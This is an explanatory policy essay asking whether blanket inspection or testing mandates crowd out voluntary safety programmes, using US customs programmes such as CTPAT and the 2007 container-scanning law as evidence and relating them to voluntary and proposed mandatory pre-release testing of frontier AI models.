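# Whether mandatory testing crowds out voluntary safety arrangements between developers and regulators

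## The question and how to tell crowding out from substitution

In a voluntary safety programme, a firm accepts safety duties or gives a public body access to its operations, although no law requires it to. The public body usually gives something in return, such as fewer inspections, quicker service, technical advice or a public mark of approval. Regulators run such programmes in customs, pollution control and aviation, and lately in the testing of AI models. Legislators sometimes decide that goodwill is not enough to ensure safety and make inspection or testing compulsory for everyone. Critics of such laws argue that compulsion removes the reasons firms had for cooperating, so firms do only what the law requires.

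The clearest case is customs. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could scan every incoming container, or it could focus on suspicious ones and reward importers who secure their own supply chains. It has taken the second approach since November 2001 through the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT). According to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, members let CBP staff check their security practices and become eligible for fewer examinations and faster processing. Almost 11,000 firms belonged in August 2025, and by the programme's own count members brought in over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. Congress has also legislated for universal scanning, and *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports* (Bakshi, Flynn and Gans, 2011) examines the law, which requires imaging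 and radiation detection for every US-bound container.

Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* covers the latest of these. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a further voluntary framework for early government access, and according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would instead make early access mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers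 would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first release, for a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, mentions several bipartisan proposals for mandatory requirements, none of them yet law. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what form AI legislation will take.

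A blanket mandate is a legal duty to inspect or test every firm, shipment or model in a class, whatever its assessed risk. Under risk-based inspection, an agency concentrates on the cases it judges most dangerous and treats the rest more lightly. CBP, for instance, gives each shipment a risk score, which a CTPAT member's standing can lower. A programme like CTPAT depends on this discretion, because an agency can only offer relief from inspections it is free to skip. The two approaches can overlap, because a blanket mandate may also reflect a judgement of risk. The American AI Security Act would require review of every "covered" model, but its drafters made a rough judgement of risk in deciding which models to cover.

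### Three outcomes that come apart

Arguments about mandates tend to conflate how many firms take part in a voluntary programme, how much those firms do beyond the legal minimum, and how safe the result is. A prediction that a law will empty the programme is only about the number of firms. Conclusions about the other two need further argument.

A pollution programme shows how little membership can mean. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, which invited companies to cut their releases of seventeen toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, recount that a manager could join by writing a short letter that promised to reduce any one of the chemicals by any amount. Up to 40 percent of the companies received a certificate although EPA could find no specific reduction in their letters, and EPA never checked whether a company kept its promise.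 Delmas and Keller (2005) describe the general worry: where a programme has no sanctions, a firm can join and live off the efforts of the others. Better rewards do not necessarily help with this. In a review of such programmes, Resources (2007) reported that larger incentives and lower barriers had brought some of them close to universal enrolment, with limited effect on how much each participant did. (The overall effect still grew, since more firms were contributing their small amounts.)

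Effort also does not translate directly into safety. CTPAT members bring in half of all imports by value, and GAO found that they were involved in about 1 percent of the security incidents that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain from 2020 to 2024. It is hard to tell from this apparently excellent record whether members are safer than comparable non-members. Share of import value is a poor baseline for share of incidents, since 81 percent of all the recorded incidents involved express door-to-door carriers. CBP's data on members also leave out some of the incidents that members reported themselves.

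Membership can fall while safety improves. In *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain*, Bakshi and Gans (2010) built a mathematical model of CTPAT in which greater inspection capacity lowers both membership and the expected cost of a disaster.

A made-up example shows how this can happen with a mandate. Suppose there are ten firms, and safety effort is measured in staff-months of testing per year. With no law, six firms belong to a voluntary programme and put in 10 each, while the other four put in 2 each, for a total of 68. The legislature then requires every firm to put in at least 8. Four members decide the programme is no longer worth the trouble, so they leave and drop to 8. The other two members stay at 10, and the four outsiders rise from 2 to 8. Membership has fallen by two thirds, but total effort has risen to 84. The last column below shows the same example with a weak law that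 requires only 3.

| | No law | Law requires 8 | Law requires 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the programme | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total effort | 68 | 84 | 44 |
| Voluntary effort lost at firms that quit | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Lowest effort at any firm | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Crowding out occurs when a law causes firms to reduce the voluntary safety effort or cooperation they provide beyond what it requires. Substitution occurs when a firm keeps doing under compulsion what it used to do by choice, with no loss of safety effort. Both occur in the middle column, where each of the four firms that quit used to put in 10 units voluntarily and now puts in the 8 that the law requires. Those 8 units are substitution, and the 2 lost units are crowding out. The four firms together lose 8 units, while the former outsiders add 24. A law can therefore crowd out some voluntary effort and still increase total effort.

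Under the weak law there is instead a net loss of 24 units, because the firms that leave give up 28 and the outsiders add only 4. With these numbers, the law breaks even when it requires 6 units. The example is biased slightly against weak laws because it assumes that the same four firms quit however low the requirement is. A law that requires very little might leave most of their reasons for joining intact.

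The table has a bottom row because overall safety may not be the sum of each firm's effort. In Bakshi and Gans's model, terrorists choose whichever container gives them the best odds, so the least careful shipper largely determines the danger. If AI safety works the same way, even the feeble law helps slightly. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced firms, and those firms had joined the voluntary arrangement, their drop from 10 to 8 might matter more than a rise from 2 to 8 elsewhere. Staff-months also don't measure other kinds of cooperation. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and it is unclear how many hours of ordinary testing would make up for losing that access.

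### When a firm joins

Why would a firm volunteer at all? Videras and Alberini (2000), in *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, list four possible reasons: to appeal to green consumers, to pre-empt regulation, to get relief from the regulator, and to gain an edge over competitors. With some regrouping, and with information added as a benefit of its own, the decision comes down to one inequality. A firm joins if

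*R* + *F* + *S* + *I* > *C*

where *R* is the value of inspection relief, *F* the value of forestalling new regulation, *S* the value of the signal that membership sends to customers, investors and officials, *I* the value of the information the firm receives, and *C* the added cost of taking part. The left-hand side is the participation threshold, the highest cost at which joining still pays. Firms differ in their costs, so at any given threshold some will join and others won't.

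*C* covers only what the firm would not have spent anyway. Bakshi and Gans note that shippers guard their containers against theft whether or not they belong to CTPAT, so the paper counts only the effort beyond that. It also cites a survey in which importers reported average compliance costs of about $66,353 in 2005, compared with about $35,006 of security spending in the last full year before joining. On these figures, the added cost is about $31,000, but this estimate is rough because spending might have risen without the programme.

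*F* is difficult to pin down because it is how far one firm's own membership lowers the probability of a law, multiplied by what the law would cost that firm. If voluntary action suffices, the whole industry escapes the law, including firms that did nothing. Carraro, Brau and Golfetto (2001), in *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements*, assume that nobody can fully exclude these free riders from an agreement's benefits. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, nevertheless find that under an explicit threat of an emissions tax, a sub-group of firms has reason to take part. One importer among thousands has little reason to think its own membership will prevent a scanning law, but one of a handful of frontier AI developers might think its membership could prevent a law, because its refusal could prompt a bill.

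*F* can also be negative for a firm that wants the law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers, presumably including Anthropic, to test for serious risks. Such a company is unlikely to be motivated by a wish to forestall regulation in general, though it may still care a good deal about which law it gets.

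A programme with generous rewards can still have few members, because agencies tend to attach conditions to the rewards. Coglianese and Nash found that the government programmes with the greatest regulatory benefits had the fewest members. EPA's Performance Track offered low priority for routine inspections and had about 500 facilities after nearly eight years. ISO 14001, a private environmental standard with somewhat similar requirements, offered no such relief but had about ten times as many facilities in the United States. Their explanation is that an agency that relaxes the rules for favoured firms attracts political criticism, so it asks more of those firms before admitting them, and *C* rises along with *R*.

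A blanket mandate can move every term:

- *R* shrinks if the agency must inspect members and non-members alike. It can also grow, if the law creates a burdensome inspection and lets the agency go easier on firms that cooperate.
- *F* loses most of its value once the law has passed, although firms may still hope to avert stricter rules later.
- *S* weakens when every firm has to take the same test, since having taken it no longer sets anyone apart. A firm can still distinguish itself by doing more than the test requires.
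- *I* may fall because the agency now briefs all covered firms, or because firms tell less to an agency that can use the answers against them, which leaves it with less to pass on.

Critics of mandates can easily overlook that the added cost of joining, *C*, changes too. A developer legally required to employ testers, keep secure facilities and write up its results has already paid for much of what a voluntary programme would require. Suppose that before the law, a firm joins because the four benefits are worth 4, 3, 2 and 2 to it, or 11 in all, and the added cost is 9. After the law, the benefits are worth 1, 1, 1 and 2, or 5 in all. If the added cost has fallen to 4, the firm stays, even though the benefits have fallen by more than half. If the cost has fallen only to 6, it quits. This example assumes that the programme still requires more than the law does. If it requires exactly what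 the law now requires, there is nothing voluntary left to join, and an empty membership list is a sign of substitution.

### What would count as evidence

Establishing crowding out requires comparing what firms do beyond the legal minimum with what the same firms would have done beyond that level without the law. Nobody observes the second quantity, and last year's figures may not be a good estimate of it.

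The record of 33/50 shows how much a before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of a voluntary programme. Releases of the seventeen chemicals it covered fell by 55 percent between 1988 and 1995, more than EPA's goal. But Coglianese and Nash report that 28 percent of the reduction came before the programme began. Releases of chemicals outside the programme fell as well. About a fifth of the total decline from 1988 to 1996 came from a single solvent that an international treaty was banning, and some of the rest may not have been real, because companies estimated their own releases. The same kind of comparison could also overstate how much a mandate reduces participation in a voluntary programme. If membership was already falling when the law arrived, anyone comparing membership before and after would attribute the whole decline to the law.

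Anticipation makes the problem worse. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model agreements that firms enter because they face a threat of legislation. Suppose a bill in committee pushes ten firms into a programme, the bill passes, and five of them leave. The programme then has five fewer members than if the bill had remained a threat indefinitely, but perhaps no fewer than if nobody had proposed it. The first comparison suits a legislature deciding whether to keep threatening or to act, but it assumes firms would keep believing a threat that nobody carries out, which seems doubtful over many years.

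Comparing members with non-members doesn't easily solve the problem, because the two groups can differ from the start. The companies that joined 33/50, for example, tended to be large and profitable, with high emissions. Innes and Sam (2008) examined whether firms joined partly because they expected lighter enforcement. If they did, a firm's past trouble with the regulator affects both its choice to join and its later conduct. Effort is also hard to measure. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) expected bias in what firms disclose voluntarily, so they used the Toxics Release Inventory, to which US facilities must report by law. Before a mandate there may be no such record, and a change in measured effort could then partly reflect the start of measurement. Even a well-measured gain in safety doesn't show what it cost, which is why Alberini and Segerson (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Programs to Improve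 Environmental Quality*, consider efficiency alongside effectiveness.

Better evidence would come from a law that covers some firms but not similar ones, or covers them at different times, with good records of both groups from well before anyone expected the law. If voluntary work then fell among the covered firms but not among the others, the law would be the likely cause. AI regulation offers few such comparisons so far. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would exempt developers below certain levels of revenue and research spending, according to Baker Botts, but very few firms are close to those thresholds. State laws start at different dates. California's took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027, according to Tam. But a frontier developer that sells across the country is likely to fall under both, and may well adopt one set of practices for all states.

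With so few developers, details about what each one does will probably be more useful than any count. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. If a mandate raised that number to 100 but developers stopped handing over models with their safeguards removed, the mandate would still have crowded out some voluntary cooperation. Until researchers can see these details, much of the evidence has to come from older industries, where thousands of firms have faced the same decision and left records of it.

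## Inspection relief as the reward for joining

Of the four benefits that can bring a firm into a voluntary programme, a blanket mandate most directly threatens relief from inspection. Relief is also the easiest benefit to value, and Bakshi and Gans valued it for CTPAT in a model where fewer inspections are the only reward for joining. This amounts to setting *F*, *S* and *I* to zero in the inequality *R* + *F* + *S* + *I* > *C*.

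### Customs, importers and attackers

The model is a sequential game. CBP first decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect containers, how many members to audit each year and how heavily to punish those that cheat. Importers then decide whether to join. Terrorists move last and pick the container that gives them the best chance of getting a weapon into the country. CBP has to choose its policy with both reactions in mind.

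Every container goes through a quick first screening, which may include radiation monitors. CBP then uses risk scores to select some containers for a second inspection, which can be anything from an x-ray image to emptying the container and opening the cartons. Relief applies only to this second inspection. In the model, a container's risk score is in effect the probability that a weapon hidden inside would get past every precaution up to and including the first screening.

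Since attackers look for the weakest point, CBP does best by making all the containers they might choose equally unattractive. Suppose it wants to hold an attacker's chance of success to 40 percent, and its second inspection misses 40 percent of weapons. CBP should then give a second inspection to a third of the containers that score 0.5, five sixths of those that score 0.8 and all of those that score 1. An attacker would have a 40 percent chance with any of these. Containers that score below 0.4 need no second inspection, because attackers would already avoid them for the better odds elsewhere.

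Members of CTPAT take precautions such as patrols, tamper-proof seals and background checks on staff, which lower their containers' scores. CBP can therefore apply one rule to everybody and still inspect members less. The danger in the model depends on the best container available to attackers, so members' precautions help only indirectly, by letting CBP skip more containers and spend its time on the rest. If a law made CBP inspect the containers it would otherwise skip, the precautions would add nothing to security in this model, even if every member kept them up.

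The queue stops CBP from inspecting everything with great care, because more inspections, or slower ones, mean a longer wait for every container that CBP selects. Bakshi and Gans assume that importers stop shipping once the expected cost of delay reaches a certain fraction of a container's value. When CBP has too few inspectors to remove the threat, it does best to raise non-members' expected cost of delay to that limit.

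### What relief is worth to an importer

An importer joins if the added cost of membership is no greater than the value of the delay it avoids. This gives a participation threshold of

c\* = (pN − pM) × w × T

where pN is the share of non-members' containers that CBP selects for the second inspection, pM is the same share for members, w is the cost of one day's delay as a share of a container's value, and T is the number of days a selected container loses, including its time in the queue. The result, c\*, is also a share of the container's value. Multiplying it by that value gives the most an importer would pay per container to be a member, including the cost of audits.

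A rough calculation shows the scale of the threshold. According to Bakshi and Gans, 15.8 million containers brought $423 billion of goods into the United States in 2004, or about $26,800 each. They cite an estimate that a day's delay costs nearly 0.5 percent of a container's value, and put the inspection rate for non-members at 5 to 6 percent. If the rate is 6 percent for non-members and 1 percent for members, and a selected container loses four days (the 1 percent and the four days are invented), the threshold is 0.05 × 0.005 × 4, or 0.1 percent of the container's value, which is about $27.

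The table compares this with two kinds of universal inspection. All amounts are illustrative and are per container.

| | Expected delay cost, member | Expected delay cost, non-member | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBP inspects 1% of members' containers and 6% of others, four days each | $5 | $32 | $27 |
| CBP inspects every container in one queue, four days each | $535 | $535 | $0 |
| CBP inspects every container, one day for members and four for others | $134 | $535 | $402 |

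In the middle row, pN and pM are both 100 percent, so the threshold is zero however long the queue is. The last row extends the model, because Bakshi and Gans assume that selected containers lose the same time whoever owns them. If members can wait in a shorter line, the threshold becomes w × (pN × TN − pM × TM), where TN and TM are the waits for non-members and members. Membership is then worth about fifteen times as much as under risk-based inspection, although CBP no longer exempts anyone from inspection.

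Whether universal inspection destroys the reward for joining depends on whether the agency can still treat members differently once it has to inspect them. The four-day wait in the last two rows is probably too short, since universal inspection would lengthen queues. Bakshi and colleagues mention widespread concern that congestion from the scanning law would significantly hinder trade. Longer queues would not change the threshold in the middle row, but doubling both waits would double the threshold in the last row.

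Importers can be worse off even when the threshold is high. Members in the last row bear $134 in delay costs per container, compared with $5 under risk-based inspection. They have more reason to belong to the programme because the law has made non-membership much worse. A legislature that judged the law by the number of members would therefore consider it successful.

The threshold also helps explain which importers join. If membership adds about $31,000 a year to an importer's costs, then at $27 a container it pays only for those that ship more than about 1,170 containers a year. If every container were inspected and members had a fast line, about 80 containers would be enough. Small importers presumably have lower costs, so the real cut-offs are less sharp than these. But FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI* reported in 2007 that large importers dominated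 the programme and many smaller companies were reluctant to join because of the cost.

These estimates depend heavily on the cost of delay. The 0.5 percent figure applies to unexpected delays. An importer that expects frequent delays can keep more stock, and the cost is then mainly the money tied up in that stock. Bakshi and Gans calculate that one extra day for all containers would cost $174 million a year to finance at 15 percent interest. That is about $11 per container, compared with $134 at the short-run rate. The $27 threshold falls to about $2.20, and an importer with $31,000 of added costs would need to ship over 14,000 containers a year to recover them. At the lower figure, relief alone seems unlikely to have attracted thousands of companies.

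A mandate may also cover only one stage of inspection. In the model, every container already goes through the first screening, and the programme still works because CBP keeps its discretion over the second stage. Bakshi and Gans count imaging as part of that second stage, so a law that required imaging of every container would remove some of CBP's discretion. CBP could still choose which containers to unpack by hand, and if unpacking causes most of the delay, firms that join might still get much of the relief.

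### More inspectors, fewer members

In the model, membership and the expected loss from an attack both fall as CBP's capacity to inspect grows. The fall in membership may seem odd, since more inspectors should make inspection a more serious threat to non-members.

The explanation lies in the limit on delay. CBP always pushes non-members to the most delay they will tolerate, so pN × w × T stays fixed at that limit. With L for the limit, the threshold becomes

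c\* = L × (1 − pM / pN)

and now depends only on how the two inspection rates compare. Suppose non-members tolerate an expected delay cost of $32 per container, as in the first row of the table. At rates of 1 and 6 percent, the threshold is $27. With more inspectors, CBP can work faster and reach further down the list of risk scores, where more of the containers belong to members. If the rates rise to 30 and 50 percent, the threshold falls to about $13, and when both reach 100 percent it is zero. Non-members are no better off at any point, but membership spares an importer less and less.

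The importers that leave the programme stop taking their extra precautions, so voluntary effort falls. Expected losses still fall because CBP's inspections more than make up for the lost precautions. If a legislature paid for enough new inspectors, the port could be safer even with fewer importers in the programme, although the inspectors might cost more than the extra safety is worth.

Bakshi and Gans prove the result about membership only under certain conditions. CBP must lack the capacity to fully deter attackers. Membership must lower risk so that the higher a risk score is, the more common it is among non-members relative to members. The number of containers must not be too large given how much inspection times vary. The share of weapons that a second inspection misses must change smoothly as CBP moves the score at which it starts inspecting. Bakshi and Gans call this a special case.

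In the model, CBP can already inspect every container but chooses not to when capacity is short. A law that forces it to do so without new inspectors therefore cannot reduce the expected loss below what CBP would achieve on its own. The law would probably increase the loss, because inspectors would spend time on containers that attackers avoid. Inspectors would also have to work faster, and so miss more, to keep delays within what importers tolerate. Such a law would crowd out voluntary effort without improving safety.

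Bakshi and Gans don't draw this conclusion, and a supporter of universal scanning could reasonably reject its premises. In their model, CBP has accurate risk scores and always makes the best use of them. A legislature might want universal inspection because it doubts this, with some reason. ABC News journalists twice shipped nuclear material into the country in containers, and government investigators twice used forged documents to bring radioactive material across inland borders. But Bakshi and Gans take these episodes as signs that inspections lacked rigour, and requiring more inspections from the same staff would not fix that.

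### Deliberate delay

CBP can make membership more attractive by increasing delays for non-members. Bakshi and Gans find that CBP may sometimes benefit from inspecting certain containers more often than security requires. This works best for containers with risk scores that are much more common among non-members, because the extra delay then falls mainly on importers outside the programme. Some of these importers join as a result, and the benefit to CBP can outweigh the burden of the unnecessary inspections.

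The paper calls this strategic delay. Under the regular pattern of risk described above, CBP would use it only on the riskiest containers, and in the paper's numerical tests CBP never used it. The model also leaves importers' delay costs out of CBP's objective, except as a limit CBP must respect. An agency that cared about those costs would find the tactic less appealing, and it would have to justify holding up lawful trade to recruit members if importers found out.

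A legislature could produce much the same effect without meaning to. If it requires a slow inspection and lets the agency exempt members of a voluntary programme or process them faster, the law creates the burden that membership relieves. An inspection requirement can therefore raise or lower membership, depending on what the law lets the agency do for members.

### Why members need audits

An importer could join, get fewer inspections and secretly skip the precautions. In the model, only audits prevent this, and Bakshi and Gans assume that audits always reveal cheating.

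Suppose that membership saves an importer B per container in delay, and that compliance costs it c. If CBP audits a share q of members each year, a cheat expects to lose q × B in relief, plus q times whatever penalty CBP imposes. Bakshi and Gans cap the penalty at some multiple k of the benefit, so honesty pays if

c ≤ q × (1 + k) × B

The members most tempted to cheat are those whose compliance costs nearly equal the value of the relief. For them c is roughly equal to B, so q must be at least 1 / (1 + k). If the penalty equals the benefit, k is 1 and CBP must audit half of all members every year. If the penalty is twice the benefit, it must audit a third.

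At the time of the paper, CBP planned to recheck members only once every three years. Bakshi and Gans concede that their 50 percent figure may be too high because they ignore other benefits of membership, which a cheating member could presumably lose as well. CBP was also short of staff to check members. Congress had ordered a trial of outside auditors, but members would have to pay for them, which makes membership more costly.

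When a programme audits its members, a mandate can weaken it in a second way. Losing inspection relief is a large part of the punishment for cheating. If a law makes that relief nearly worthless, an importer that stays for another reason, such as its reputation, has little to fear from losing its place in the faster line. It could still lose the reputation, but only if CBP expels it and customers notice. Membership could therefore hold steady while members' precautions get worse.

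### What members reported

The best evidence on the model's inputs comes from a survey of members that University of Virginia researchers carried out for CBP (Diop and Hartman, 2007, *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey*). According to Bakshi and Gans, 1,756 members replied, 953 of them importers. The $31,000 used above is the difference between two averages from the importers' answers.

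The programme may have been a much smaller commitment for a typical member than averages like these suggest. FreightWaves' report on early results gave average spending in 2007 as $67,811, "with a mean of $7,500". The second number is presumably the median. If so, half of the companies spent $7,500 or less, and some very large spenders pulled the average up. Even if the whole $7,500 was an added cost of membership, a company could recover it at $27 a container by shipping about 280 containers a year.

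The answers on inspections fit the model less well. Fewer inspections were a central economic incentive for joining, but only 35.4 percent of the 814 importers who answered reported a decrease. Another 44.1 percent reported no change, 6.6 percent reported more inspections, and the rest didn't know or said the question did not apply.

CBP nevertheless found the results encouraging, because it had considerably increased inspections since September 2001. An importer whose inspection rate stayed level while other companies' rates rose got relief, even though it would have answered "no change" in the survey. The model's threshold depends on this gap between members' and non-members' inspection rates, which a survey of members cannot measure. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) was less positive, saying that importers were paying more than $30,000 a year for benefits they had not yet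 fully realised.

Many members, then, stayed even though they saw no relief. They may have expected it later or valued something else. The later *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program* (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021) lends some support to the second explanation. It lists contractual obligations, marketability, brand reputation and mutual recognition between countries' programmes among the factors for joining and staying, and a lack of relief from examinations among the complaints. About half of the participants still thought the benefits outweighed the costs, according to CT Strategies' *A Holistic Assessment of CBP's CTPAT Program*.

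### When membership also makes a firm safer

A more recent model gives importers a second reason to join. Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş (2022), in *Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership*, assume that members are harder to attack, partly because of their own precautions and partly because the government trains and advises them. The attacker may be a smuggler or counterfeiter as well as a terrorist, and chooses a target after seeing how well each firm has protected itself. A firm joins if

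yearly cost of compliance ≤ value of delay avoided + reduction in expected losses from infiltration

The first term on the right is essentially Bakshi and Gans's threshold, summed over a year's containers. If the government inspects everyone in one queue, that term disappears but the second can remain, so the threshold need not fall to zero. The second term also disappears if universal inspection deters attackers completely, since a firm that nobody attacks gains nothing from better security. However, Nikoofal and colleagues show that inspecting every container may not deter attackers, because inspectors miss some of what they look for and an attack can still be worth trying when a firm's own security is weak enough.

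They agree with Bakshi and Gans about capacity, though for a slightly different reason. Ample capacity shortens the queue for everyone, so members gain less by avoiding it. Members also shorten the queue by needing fewer inspections, and non-members get the shorter wait without joining. A programme can therefore become harder to expand as it grows.

The paper applies the model to the ten largest US importers of 2017. When capacity is plentiful, the government can enrol Walmart, Home Depot, Lowe's, Samsung, Dollar Tree and LG without offering them fewer inspections. Dole and Chiquita, which ship perishable fruit and so have ten times the hourly delay cost, join only if they get relief. If this is right, a mandate that ended relief would mainly drive away firms for which delay is expensive and the loss from an attack is relatively small. The results for particular firms deserve little weight,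 though, because the paper uses share prices in estimating losses and lists LG's as $70,800, which looks like a price in Korean won.

A firm also has to notice the security benefit before it can act on it. Nikoofal and colleagues describe this benefit as hidden and intangible, and advise governments to advertise it and subsidise members' security. In their model, firms calculate the benefit correctly. Real importers may never have had a weapon or drugs planted in their containers, so they could easily treat the benefit as zero. They would then respond to a mandate much as the importers in Bakshi and Gans's model would.

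### What the models leave out

Bakshi and Gans count only routine inspection relief, so their threshold is a lower bound on what membership is worth. They mention that members could also be first in line when a port reopened after an attack, a benefit that universal inspection might leave intact. Their model has a single class of member, but CBP can vary the reward among members. GAO reported in 2008 that importers received benefits in three tiers, depending on how far CBP had validated their security.

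Predicting with the model how many importers would leave requires knowing how compliance costs vary across firms and how much membership lowers risk, which Bakshi and Gans say are difficult to estimate accurately. In their numerical work, the best inspection rate for non-members could be far above the actual 5 to 6 percent. They also hesitate to compare the model's predictions with actual membership, which then covered about 30 percent of container traffic. According to the Borders, Trade, and Immigration Institute, a research centre led by the University of Houston, a 2017 GAO report found that the programme was still not adequately demonstrating its benefits to members.

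Neither model includes a statutory mandate. In both, the government sets inspection rates freely and can change them to attract members. The zero threshold under universal inspection comes from entering a rate of 100 percent into a formula derived for an agency with that discretion. A real law might include waivers, missed deadlines or a separate queue for trusted firms, and each of these would change the rates and waiting times that go into the formula.

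## Two cargo laws that required 100 percent inspection

In August 2007 the US Congress put two blanket mandates for cargo into one statute, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act. One required foreign ports to scan every sea container bound for the United States. The other required physical screening of all cargo on passenger aircraft. The government has repeatedly postponed the container mandate, but the air cargo mandate took effect and led to a new voluntary programme.

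### What the container law requires

Under the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, a container may enter the United States only if it was scanned at a foreign port with imaging equipment and radiation detectors before being loaded onto a ship. The rule was to cover containers loaded from 1 July 2012. It exempts military cargo but not the cargo of importers with good security.

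The same section of the Code also requires "screening" of every container, which is much easier. For sea cargo, screening means reviewing data about a shipment to judge its risk. CBP can do this by computer and then scan or search only the containers it considers high-risk. The 2007 law would have required every container to be scanned.

An earlier version, passed in October 2006, required universal scanning only once the equipment had met certain conditions, such as a low rate of false alarms. In 2007 Congress turned these conditions into grounds for delay. The Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department (DHS) includes CBP, can postpone the deadline by two years for any port or group of ports. To do so, the Secretary must certify to Congress that at least two of six problems exist:

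- no suitable scanning system is for sale
- the systems raise too many false alarms
- ports cannot buy, install or operate them
- they do not work with existing equipment
- they would significantly slow trade
- they do not automatically flag suspicious cargo

The Secretary can renew the postponement every two years, and the law sets no limit on renewals.

Another provision of the U.S. Code required scanning at the 22 busiest American ports by the end of 2007. CBP now checks every arriving container for radiation and examines the roughly 5 percent of sea containers considered high-risk with x-rays or gamma rays, according to *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, a 2016 Congressional Budget Office study. Universal radiation scanning therefore already exists alongside CTPAT without removing members' relief at the later stages. The 2007 law would have made imaging universal too.

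### The pilot ports

In December 2006, CBP and the Department of Energy announced a trial of full scanning. GAO described the trial's progress to a Senate subcommittee in June 2008 and listed seven ports, but its report that August listed six. At the four ports with partial scanning, CBP typically planned to cover one terminal.

| Pilot port | Planned scanning | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2006 |
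|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | All | 2,058 |
| Puerto Cortés, Honduras | All | 77,707 |
| Southampton, UK | All | 31,780 |
| Busan, South Korea | Part | 610,061 |
| Salalah, Oman | Part | 81,333 |
| Singapore | Part | 376,846 |
| Hong Kong | Part | 1,333,812 |

The three ports with full scanning shipped about 111,500 containers a year to the United States, or roughly 1 percent of the total. The two agencies spent about $60 million on these ports, which is around $540 for each container shipped in one year, although the equipment should last much longer.

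Even these small ports had trouble. Rain broke a radiation scanner at Southampton and reduced scanning for two weeks, and extreme heat caused problems at Qasim. Southampton had no way to send containers through the scanners if they arrived on one ship and left on another. British customs moved staff from other work to run the trial and said it could do this for six months but not permanently. British privacy law barred officials from sharing data on containers that posed no specific risk, so the two sides had to negotiate a workaround.

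The pilot tested feasibility and could not have revealed much about participation in CTPAT. An importer that brought a few containers through Southampton and hundreds through other ports would have kept nearly all of its inspection relief.

### The objections of customs bodies

The World Customs Organization (WCO), which represented 173 customs administrations, passed a unanimous resolution against the scanning requirement in December 2007, with the United States abstaining. The WCO warned of delays and congested ports, and said that universal scanning would be "tantamount to abandonment of risk management". European and Asian officials thought the requirement could be a barrier to trade, and some warned that their governments might require the United States to scan its own exports in return. CBP told GAO that it did not have the staff, equipment or space to scan exports.

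Customs officials also argued that scanning every container could make ports less safe. A senior WCO official told GAO that officers studied the images of high-risk containers very thoroughly, and might lose focus if they had to review images of every container. This is plausible given how much their workload would grow. If 12 million containers arrive each year and officers image 5 percent of them, they have 600,000 images to review. Universal scanning would give them twenty times as many. If the number of officers stayed the same and they gave every image equal attention, an officer who used to spend ten minutes on each image would have thirty seconds. More staff would help, as would software that picks out suspicious images.

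Senior CBP officials also objected that the law damaged the agency's credibility with partner governments. They said countries had joined the pilot on the understanding that its results would guide any further steps. Congress set the 2012 deadline in August 2007, two months before the first pilot ports began full operation. If the officials were right, the law made some voluntary cooperation harder for a reason unrelated to inspection relief, and Congress could have avoided the problem by waiting for the results.

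### Reports of reluctant companies

The most direct evidence that the law discouraged volunteers is in GAO's August 2008 report. Many countries were then setting up trusted-trader programmes similar to CTPAT. Industry officials told GAO that some companies were reluctant to join because universal scanning would remove one of the main benefits, a lower chance of examination. CBP and WCO officials said that some countries were reluctant to create programmes because they believed universal scanning would make them unnecessary.

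These accounts match the prediction of Bakshi and Gans's model that importers lose interest in membership when it no longer spares them delay, but they are second-hand. GAO did not name any company that had decided against joining or say how many had. Its industry sources included a trade advisory committee to CBP and a federation of private port operators, and it cautioned that the views of the foreign officials it met could not be generalised. In June, CBP officials had told GAO only that the requirement might be a disincentive.

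The people GAO spoke to also had reasons to oppose the law. CBP would have had to find officers to review the images, when 40 permanent posts in its overseas inspection programme had attracted nine qualified applicants. Port operators might have had to pay for scanners. What these people told GAO may well be accurate, but it is hard for anyone else to check a claim that companies are reluctant.

In its own conclusion, GAO gave a different reason, that concerns about cost and logistics might dissuade governments and businesses from taking part. The two problems would need different remedies. If companies stayed away because they expected to lose inspection relief, CBP could have offered members another advantage, but that would not have helped a port that could not afford scanners.

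Figures in the same report suggest that interest in these programmes remained high. About 70 countries had begun to develop their own, and 154 had signed letters of intent to adopt the international standards behind them. CTPAT had more than 8,400 members by May 2008, nine months after the law passed. These figures don't rule out an effect from the law, because they might have been higher without it. Companies may also have been reluctant for a reason that predated the law. WCO and industry representatives said there was little incentive to join a programme that other countries did not recognise.

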